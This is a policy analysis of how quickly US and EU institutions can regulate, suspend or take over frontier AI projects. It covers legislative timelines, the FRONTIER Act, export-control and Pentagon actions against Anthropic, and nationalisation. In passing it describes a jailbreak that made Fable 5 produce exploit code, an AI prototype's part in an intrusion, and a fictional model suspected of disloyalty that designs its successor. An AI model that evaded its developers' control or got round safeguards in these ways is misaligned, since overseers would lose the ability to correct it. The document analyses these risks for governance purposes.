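| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | In force |
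| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | Signed, not yet in effect |
| Executive Order 14409 | Signed in June 2026 | June 2026 | None | 2 months to a voluntary framework | In force, but voluntary for companies |

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act had no rules for general-purpose models. Legislators wrote most of the present ones after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and the rules took effect 32 months later, in August 2025. The Commission could not fine anyone under them for another year, and developers of models already on sale in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

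SB 53 took longer than it seems, because it was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt, after SB 1047. Twenty-three months passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the first duty under SB 53. The second bill was also milder, mostly requiring developers to disclose information, whereas SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut their models down completely.

Legislators can pass a bill quickly, but most of the delay may come afterward. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in three months, but negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul and a late starting date added another nineteen months before the law takes effect. Hochul's amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and dropped a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

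The executive order was fastest because it needed only the president's signature. But it created no duty for companies, and the next president can revoke it.

### Attempts to override the states

While states were legislating on AI, the House of Representatives and the White House tried to stop them. In May 2025 the House approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed the ban in July by a vote of 99 to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order can't override those laws itself. Only Congress or a court can, so Trump has also urged Congress to pass a law that supersedes them.

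Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill to override state AI laws. LawAI, a legal research group, reports that he persuaded Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. Their draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft came out in the same week as Executive Order 14409 and soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which requires independent audits of developers. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* describes the timing as unlikely to be a coincidence.

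Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. This was about three and a half months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model that caused alarm, which is fairly quick for Congress. In mid-September, Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay the autumn recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). No federal law has yet overridden state AI laws.

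### Counting the doublings

A simple way to compare these delays with AI progress is

doublings during a delay = delay ÷ doubling time

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Progress was slower when the European Union drafted its AI Act. *AI 2027* cites an earlier METR estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024.

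| Delay | Doublings at 7 months | Growth in time horizon | Doublings at 3.6 months | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 months (EU AI Act) | 7.3 | about 160 times | 14.2 | about 18,000 times |
| 22 months (RAISE Act) | 3.1 | 9 times | 6.1 | about 70 times |
| 12 months (SB 53) | 1.7 | 3 times | 3.3 | 10 times |
| 2 months (voluntary framework) | 0.3 | 1.2 times | 0.6 | 1.5 times |

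The largest figure is hard to take literally. METR finds that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and a task 18,000 times longer would take one person more than two centuries. Nobody knows whether the trend could continue that far. But the row for New York's RAISE Act is close to what has happened. When the bill was introduced in March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. By November 2026 the time horizon had grown up to 27-fold, and the law's duties had still not begun. METR had, however, switched to harder tasks between the two measurements.

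Danger does not rise in step with a model's time horizon. The measure counts a model as capable of a task if it succeeds half the time, so an attacker who needed ten such steps in a row, with no second tries, would succeed about once in a thousand attempts. Danger also depends on safeguards, on who can use the model and on what defenders do with the same technology. It can also rise suddenly. GPT-5.6 Sol never beat the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, while the next generation beat it in every completed run. The danger that should concern legislators may therefore stay the same through one doubling and rise sharply with the next.

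The number of doublings also doesn't measure how obsolete a law is. A duty to assess catastrophic risk applies equally well to models that can work for an hour or a week. Fixed numerical thresholds become outdated much faster. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Parshall assumes, a developer could match a model trained at SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations two years later with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and fall outside the law. Governor Gavin Newsom had a related worry when he vetoed SB 1047: that its focus on the largest models might give the public a false sense of security.

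### Nine months or forty years

In *AI 2027*, a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence in December. The coder is an AI that can do the programming work of the lab's best engineer faster and more cheaply. Even a government that noticed it on the first day would have only nine months to respond before superintelligence.

No law in the table would have taken effect in time. At the pace of California's SB 53, the governor would sign a bill in December, and its first duties would begin three months after superintelligence arrived. The EU AI Act's 51 months are more than five times the length of the whole period.

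Shorter actions do better by the calendar but still lose a lot of ground. Suppose a government needs 18 days from the first warning until the company obeys. At METR's current doubling time, time horizons would grow by about 12 per cent in those 18 days, which few officials would notice. In the story, the cost depends on the month. In March, when AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress four times faster, 18 days are worth 72 days of ordinary progress. In June, at ten times, they are worth six months. In September, OpenBrain makes a year of algorithmic progress every week, so the government's 18 days give the project

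18 ÷ 7 ≈ 2.6 years

of progress. Diminishing returns might reduce this, but the model that officials finally stopped could be very different from the one they had been warned about.

The same calculation applies to a pause. If the government stopped the project at once and took 18 days to decide whether it could resume, OpenBrain would forgo those 2.6 years of progress, and its Chinese rival would cut its two-month lag by 18 days. The fictional executives can therefore present even a short pause as a serious sacrifice.

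If AI spreads as electricity did, over about 40 years, the same delays hardly matter. Eighteen days is about 0.1 per cent of that period. A law that took as long as the EU AI Act, counted up to the first possible fine, would take 13 per cent of it, leaving legislators time to find and correct their mistakes several times.

### Must law keep pace with capability?

Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the doubling calculation makes the wrong comparison, because they think law has to keep up with how AI is used. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute gives an example of how far use can lag behind capability. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top tenth of people taking the bar exam, but that was very little evidence of whether it could practise law.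 If legislators had rushed to regulate AI lawyers because of that score, they would have been regulating something that barely existed.

They also argue that governments can regulate dangerous uses as they arise, and in one of their examples a regulator did act quickly. After the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, in which automated trading may have played a part, the US Securities and Exchange Commission approved new circuit breakers for individual shares on 10 June, 35 days later. The commission could do this because Congress had given it power over exchanges decades earlier, and because everybody had just seen what went wrong.

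The objection holds for hiring, medicine and most of the economy, but it is weak for harms that don't depend on wide adoption. The OpenAI prototype that took part in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face had no customers. A regulator who waited for the technology to spread would have had no product on the market to regulate before the break-in, which came about two months after the first signs of trouble inside OpenAI.

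A faster legislature might not have helped either. SB 53 had been in force for six months by then, but it defined an incident too narrowly, and IFP concludes that it didn't require OpenAI to disclose this one. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that hacking has been a federal crime since the 1980s, whether a person or an AI does it. But the main federal statute punishes intentional break-ins, and it is far from clear who intended this one. Old laws also mostly punish harm after it happens, which is of little use if the harm is irreversible.

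### Making decisions in advance

A legislature can save time later by delegating the power to update its rules in advance. The EU AI Act lets the Commission change the computing threshold without a new law and designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. In California, a state department will recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year from 2027, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

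The FRONTIER Act would delegate more authority than any current American law on frontier AI. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and license independent verification organisations (IVOs) to assess the largest labs. An IVO would have to explain in its licence application how its methods will keep pace with technology, and would lose its licence if those methods became obsolete. These conditions are a sensible way to keep the law current without amending it.

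But delegated rules take time too. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows 180 days for the first regulations and a year after enactment for the companies' frameworks. At METR's pace, time horizons would grow tenfold in that year. Agencies normally have to publish a draft rule and consider comments, though general administrative law lets them skip this step for good cause. The under secretary may only raise the computing threshold, even though the under secretary is supposed to account for improvements in algorithms, which would usually mean lowering it. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

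*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the only basis for the new office is a single line in the bill's definitions. The earlier Great American AI Act draft would also have put the government's testing centre into law. The FRONTIER Act leaves that to a separate bill, which the House Science Committee (2026) approved. That bill would give the Commerce Department 60 days to set up the centre. If the new office has no experts, delegating power to it would move the delay from Congress to the Commerce Department.

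Triggers can speed up decisions. A trigger based on computing power is easy to check and applies before training is finished, but computing power is a poor measure of what the model can do. Capability is a more direct measure of danger, but somebody has to run the right test. The FRONTIER Act uses both kinds of trigger. Its general duties begin at 10^26 operations, and developers that earn and spend more face stricter ones. Its emergency power depends on "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model evading its developer's control.

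An IVO that found such a risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the commerce secretary. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), the secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination and would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it by making a new finding. The company would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

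Such an order would not require a new law and would fit well within the nine months of *AI 2027*. A secretary would still find it hard to sign in September of that scenario, because a 45-day suspension would use up three quarters of OpenBrain's lead over China.

Developers would need an IVO only if, over the past three years, they had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. A smaller lab with a much better algorithm could receive an emergency order, but it would have no IVO to notice that the order was needed.

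### Anthropic's rival draft

In June 2026 Anthropic called for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reports that the company also opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed a "rigorous" federal one. In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill has much in common with the FRONTIER Act, including a similar threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion, but it would make stopping a model much harder.

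| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Commerce licenses them | They register with Commerce and certify themselves |
| Warning of imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours of completing the assessment |
| Who can stop a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Role of judges | Review an order after it is issued | Decide every question first, without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators |
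| Updating the rules | Commerce can write and revise standards | Only Congress can |
| State law | Overrides state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | Does much the same, and also stops state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on those grounds |

Anthropic's draft bill would let labs pay their evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) cites a lawyer's warning that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Hashim also objects that the court would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public, but wouldn't have to consider the harm of leaving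 the model alone.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's researchers have a memo full of suspicious but inconclusive findings about Agent-4 in September 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO with access to the company's records might refer such a case within three days, and the secretary could act on a preliminary determination. Under Anthropic's draft, government lawyers would have to persuade a judge with the same evidence that failed to convince half of OpenBrain. Even a two-week hearing, which would be quick for a federal court, would give Agent-4 time to do two more years' worth of research.

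There is a reasonable case for involving a judge first, because a secretary who could suspend any model on a preliminary finding could also punish a company for its politics. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* notes that Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk. A 45-day suspension is also a long time for a business to wait, whereas at the pace of late 2026, AI time horizons would grow only about 9 per cent during a two-week hearing. The choice between the bills therefore depends partly on whether one fears a fast takeover more than an abusive government.

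The draft's rigidity is harder to defend. Hashim points out that Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might become able to improve itself without human help in 2027. A company that expects this has little reason to want a law that only Congress can update. But Hashim thinks the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in its rules on company security, models that escape containment and automated AI research, which are the main concerns in fast-takeover stories. After the leak, Anthropic said its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

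In the Senate, Anthropic has also resisted giving the Commerce Department strong powers. Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill on advanced AI when disagreements with the company put it on hold. Newsquawk, relaying a Punchbowl report, says Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly and objected to giving the Commerce Department ongoing power to stop models.

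### What the new Congress can pass

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that haven't passed by then lapse, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors will have to introduce it again. Any bill will also need President Trump's signature, or a two-thirds majority in each house to override a veto, which would take many Republican votes.

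This probably rules out the most drastic proposals. Semafor reports that Senator Bernie Sanders planned a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, but a president who avoided even mandatory licensing seems very unlikely to sign one. A compromise on audits, incident reports and limited emergency powers looks more plausible, because the president would get the federal override he has asked for and his own commerce secretary would hold the emergency powers. The FRONTIER Act already has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

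The Democrats' victory makes that exchange harder in one respect. They no longer need to give up state laws to have their proposals considered, and some may not want to trade those laws for powers that this administration would exercise. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place but thinks they could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Congressional committees can do some of that oversight without the president by holding hearings and issuing subpoenas. Congress can also attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that the president would be reluctant to veto.

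Suppose the new Congress works quickly and the president signs something like the FRONTIER Act at the end of June 2027. The first regulations would be due in late December, the same month OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in AI 2027. The companies' frameworks would follow in June 2028. At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, would have doubled about five more times by then. The bill sets no waiting period for the emergency power, so the secretary could use it from the first day. But until Commerce had licensed some IVOs, the secretary would have to rely on other sources for warning.

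## Powers to stop, direct or take over an AI project

The FRONTIER Act would give the commerce secretary an explicit power to suspend an AI model. The secretary, Howard Lutnick, already used an export law to force one off the market in June 2026.

### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners, for use in defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and its own staff spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to defeat Fable 5's safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

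Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a narrower technique that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026).

On Friday 12 June officials called Anthropic about the problem. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* gives two different accounts of the calls. A source close to the company says officials asked it to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes and gave no details. A senior official says the company didn't take the problem seriously enough and claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was out of reach at a wellness retreat. The source denies there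 was a retreat.

At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received an is-informed letter, a Commerce Department notice that imposes an export licence requirement on one named company without a published rule. The letter barred foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, whom the letter didn't cover. Its other models stayed available.

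Two weeks later Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for selected partners. These were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). The exemption also covered foreign employees of the partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

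The government responded very quickly. It had Fable 5 off the market three days after release, and the company selling it complied within hours of the order. The government could move this fast partly because the model was on sale, so a company with skilled researchers could try it and report what they found. Officials also saved time by acting before they fully understood the problem. Most of the joint work on the evidence happened in the two and a half weeks when the model was off the market.

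### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Officials told Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. If that was right, anyone who learned the technique could use those abilities for as long as action was delayed.

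Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much less alarming account. The company found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. It trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. It adds that CAISI, as the government's testing centre was then called, tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

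Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake in this conclusion, but anyone who has the prompts can check whether weaker models give the same answers. The government's letter gave no details of the danger. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the better case about how serious the jailbreak was. It is harder to fault officials for worrying on the Friday afternoon, when they couldn't yet know how widely the technique would work. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* likewise allows that the order may have reflected a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response.

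### Is using a model an export?

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two provisions the Commerce Department relied on. One lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The department had regularly sent is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

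It isn't clear that Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Canada sends Fable 5 a question, an answer crosses the border but the model's weights stay on Anthropic's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department itself had said that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many legislators thought existing law didn't cover it.

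The department could reply that foreigners can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing because, under the same rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export, even though an expert could reconstruct its source code with a lot of work. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He thinks the law fits the weights well and might also cover dangerous outputs, such as code for a cyberattack. But he thinks a ban on all foreign use would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

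No judge has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* notes that the company dropped the case once access returned. The government can therefore threaten another company with the same kind of letter, and that company won't know whether the letter is valid.

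Lutnick needed few people's agreement to send the letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none, as S&P Global (2026) reports. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. Kessler denied that the decision rested on a phone call and said the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, pointing to CAISI.

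Skipping the review saved time but left out the officials most likely to ask whether older models could do the same thing. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply to everyone. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under President George W. Bush, saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode, according to CyberScoop. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that the government had reviewed the model before launch. Some critics also suspected a grudge against Anthropic, because the company was already in court against the Pentagon and officials reportedly had no plans to restrict similar models from other companies.

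The government soon restrained another company without sending a letter. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at officials' request, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Executive Order 14409.

### What the order left running

The order stopped all public access, which was more than its terms required, because Anthropic could not separate the users it covered from the rest. Employees who were neither citizens nor permanent residents also lost the right to use Mythos 5 for two weeks and Fable 5 for eighteen days. Rozenshtein points out that some of them might have been the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

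American staff could lawfully keep using both models for research. The order also didn't prohibit the company from training a successor, since training a model in an American data centre with American engineers is not an export. Losing foreign colleagues may have slowed that work, and a longer loss of revenue would have made it harder to fund, but neither would have stopped it.

A similar letter about Agent-4 in *AI 2027* would have had little effect. Agent-4 has no customers, and OpenBrain already requires everyone who works on its models to have a security clearance. The letter might have removed a few foreign researchers, perhaps including some who were worried about the model, while Agent-4 continued to design its successor. Lutnick's success in June is therefore good evidence that Washington can withdraw a product quickly, but little evidence that it could halt a project inside a lab.

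The government has other instruments, which the table lists roughly in order of force.

| Instrument | Authority | Likely delay | Main legal weakness | Effect on internal AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | The government's freedom to choose what it buys | Weeks or months of negotiation | The company can refuse | Only what the company accepts |
| Exclusion as a supply-chain risk | Two procurement laws | Days to declare, months to complete | Two courts have reached different results | None directly |
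| Is-informed letter | Export-control law | Hours or days | Remote use may not be an export | Restricts foreign staff |
| Defense Production Act | Priority contracts and allocation | Days or weeks, if the law is in force | Congress wrote it to increase production | Could divert computing power |
| Court order | A law the company is breaking | Days for a temporary order, months for a ruling | No federal law specifically bans dangerous training | Could halt it, if a judge finds grounds |
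| Public ownership | An act of Congress, with compensation | Months or years | The president probably can't do it alone | Could halt it |

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In *AI 2027*, the White House controls OpenBrain mainly by adding conditions to a contract, which OpenBrain accepts. In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's terms, but the company refused.

In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic's contract prohibited using its AI for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to drop both restrictions. Grantham-Philips reported in *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* that Anthropic could lose its contract if he refused, and that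 officials warned they might also label the company a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act. Losing the contract was not much of a threat, since The UnPopulist puts the contract's value at $200 million and investors valued the company at $965 billion that May.

The other two threats contradicted each other, because the government would have used the DPA to force Anthropic to supply a product the military needed and the label to exclude that same product as a hazard. Amodei refused on 26 February. The administration then apparently dropped the DPA threat, according to Lawfare, and chose the label. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. President Trump had also banned them across the government.

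Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the Pentagon's reasons for the label. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation, which press reports identified as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A senior Pentagon official wrote that this raised concern that the company might make its software stop working. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote kill switch.

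Hegseth had applied the label under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and blocked the government-wide ban. She found that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

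The majority in Washington read the law to cover anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working as the military needs, whatever their motive. They thought Anthropic's ability to shape Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version was enough for the law to apply. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because the company refused a contract term, not because of its opinions. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had aimed the law at sabotage and deception, and warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks it probably will.

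The Pentagon's supporters have a reasonable point about dependence. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute argues that the August ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). Anthropic's lawyer had argued at the May hearing that a government with such doubts could simply stop buying from the company (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

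If the majority's reading stands, Washington can threaten almost any AI supplier with exclusion, because they all retrain their models. But exclusion only ends purchases, and Anthropic kept training models and released Fable 5 three months after the label. A government worried about runaway research would lose some influence by excluding a lab, since it can't add safety conditions to a contract it has cancelled.

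### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act (DPA) in 1950, during the Korean War. Its first title lets the president allocate scarce materials and services, and require businesses to accept government defence contracts and put them ahead of other work (Schadlow, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*). The original law also included a power to requisition property, which Congress let expire in 1953 (Taxpayers for Common Sense).

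In an analysis republished by LawAI, Rozenshtein argues that the legality of Hegseth's threat depends on what the government demands. An order to serve the Pentagon before other customers would resemble ordinary uses of the law. An order to supply the same model without Anthropic's contractual restrictions would be more debatable. If the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic train a version without safeguards, the company could answer that it doesn't make such a product, and that the law lets the government demand priority over other customers but not decide what a company makes.

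A president who wanted to stop research would have to use a law about increasing production for almost the opposite purpose. One way would be to claim so much of a lab's computing power for defence work that little remained for training. The president in *AI 2027* goes further and moves rivals' computing power to OpenBrain, but only after the rivals' leaders agree not to sue. Without such an agreement, a judge would probably ask whether Congress meant the law to let the president shut projects down.

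The president could sign an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA) within a day, provided the law was in force. It lapsed for several weeks in late 2025. Congress then extended it, but most of its powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts that take priority over other work, according to the law firm Haynes Boone. Using the law against AI companies could also make renewal harder. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned in February 2026 that Hegseth's threat, if carried out, would "shatter the bipartisan consensus" behind it (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism*, 2026).

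### How courts could help or hinder

A federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within a day or two and, in an emergency, even before hearing the other side. Such an order could require a lab to stop using a model internally, and anyone who disobeyed would be in contempt of court. But somebody has to bring a case and show that the company is probably breaking a law. No federal law specifically forbids training a model that may be disloyal. A state attorney general might try an older doctrine such as public nuisance, but would have to persuade the judge that a model that has not been released endangers the public.

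In most of the recent cases, companies have instead asked judges to stop the government. Judge Lin granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in late March, which gave it some protection while its case continued. Her full ruling came 171 days after the company sued, and the Washington court's came after 200 days. At METR's current doubling time, the length of tasks that AI can complete would grow to about three and a half times its starting value in 200 days.

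Unless a judge steps in early, this slowness favours whoever acts first. In April the Washington court refused to suspend the Pentagon's label while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during an active conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. An emergency order to stop a training run might get similar treatment. Even if judges eventually struck the order down, it could stay in force throughout a crisis lasting a few months. The legal weaknesses in the table therefore matter less in a fast takeover than they seem to, as long as the company obeys in the meantime. Anthropic obeyed the export order in June although it thought the order was wrong, and it negotiated instead of suing.

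### Taking over the company

A president who seized a lab without authorization from Congress would face a precedent from the Korean War. On 8 April 1952, President Truman took control of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled on 2 June that he had no power to do so without Congress. The DPA still contained its requisition power at the time, but the government had considered the procedure too cumbersome for the emergency. Truman held the mills for most of the eight weeks before the ruling, a long time in a fast-takeover scenario, but then had to return them.

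Congress could authorise a takeover, though the Constitution would require it to pay the owners fair value. At its May valuation, Anthropic alone would cost roughly as much as the United States spends on defence in a year. Legislators would also have to decide who runs the lab and what happens to its foreign staff, so a bill would probably take months even in an emergency.

The government could instead take partial ownership. In 2025 it acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel and a "golden share" in US Steel that gives the president a veto over some company decisions. A similar share in a lab could include a veto over large training runs. Intel agreed to its deal in exchange for money the government had already promised it, and US Steel agreed so that the government would approve its sale to a Japanese firm. A lab would need a comparable reason to agree.

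Full ownership is the instrument that reaches internal research most directly, because an owner can tell the staff to stop.

### Arguments over nationalisation

Events have lent support to Aschenbrenner's argument that a startup shouldn't control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. On the day Lutnick lifted the controls, CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Voters can remove a president but not the chief executive of a private company. Public ownership would also make a lab much easier to observe, since officials would no longer need permission to learn which models it uses internally. If the government merged the American labs, they would stop racing each other, and the combined project could use part of its lead to work on safety.

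The most serious objection to a single government project is that it would concentrate too much power. A government that wants to use AI for mass surveillance currently has to find a company willing to supply it, and in February 2026 one company refused. If the government owned the labs, no company could refuse. Leaders have also always depended on soldiers and officials, some of whom may disobey an illegal order. If obedient AIs did much of their work, a president could need the cooperation of far fewer people. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* leaves ten to twenty people with this kind of power.

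The Pentagon dispute gives this fear some support. One federal judge found that the administration punished a lab for its opinions, although the appeals court in Washington found no such motive behind the other designation. It would be naive to design a national AI project assuming that no future president would misuse it.

A classified government project also raises practical objections. Rozenshtein warned in June that restricting foreign employees would deprive American labs of talent they depend on, and such a project would probably restrict them more. Rival labs and outside evaluators would no longer check the project's work. China might treat it as a weapons programme and speed up its own. The officials in charge would still have to judge whether a model was loyal, and they would have a stake in the answer, as the NSA does when it assesses hacking tools it also wants to use.

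Private ownership could also concentrate power dangerously, because a company that reached superintelligence first might become stronger than the government meant to regulate it. The danger therefore depends largely on how many people could stop the project and whether they answer to different institutions. A nationalised project with a Senate-confirmed head, outside auditors and a second lab under separate control might be safer than a private monopoly, but one run from the White House under a secret order probably wouldn't be.

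Nationalisation makes most sense if superintelligence is close and one project is well ahead, but that is also when the project's owner would have the most power to abuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would see little reason to run the risks of nationalisation, because they expect no single lab to gain such an advantage.

### Slowing down voluntarily

A lab can stop its own research without any of these legal difficulties. "Pacing the Frontier", the lab employees' open letter about automated AI research, appeared on 28 July 2026. Nolan lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who heads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, among the signers. The signers were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them.

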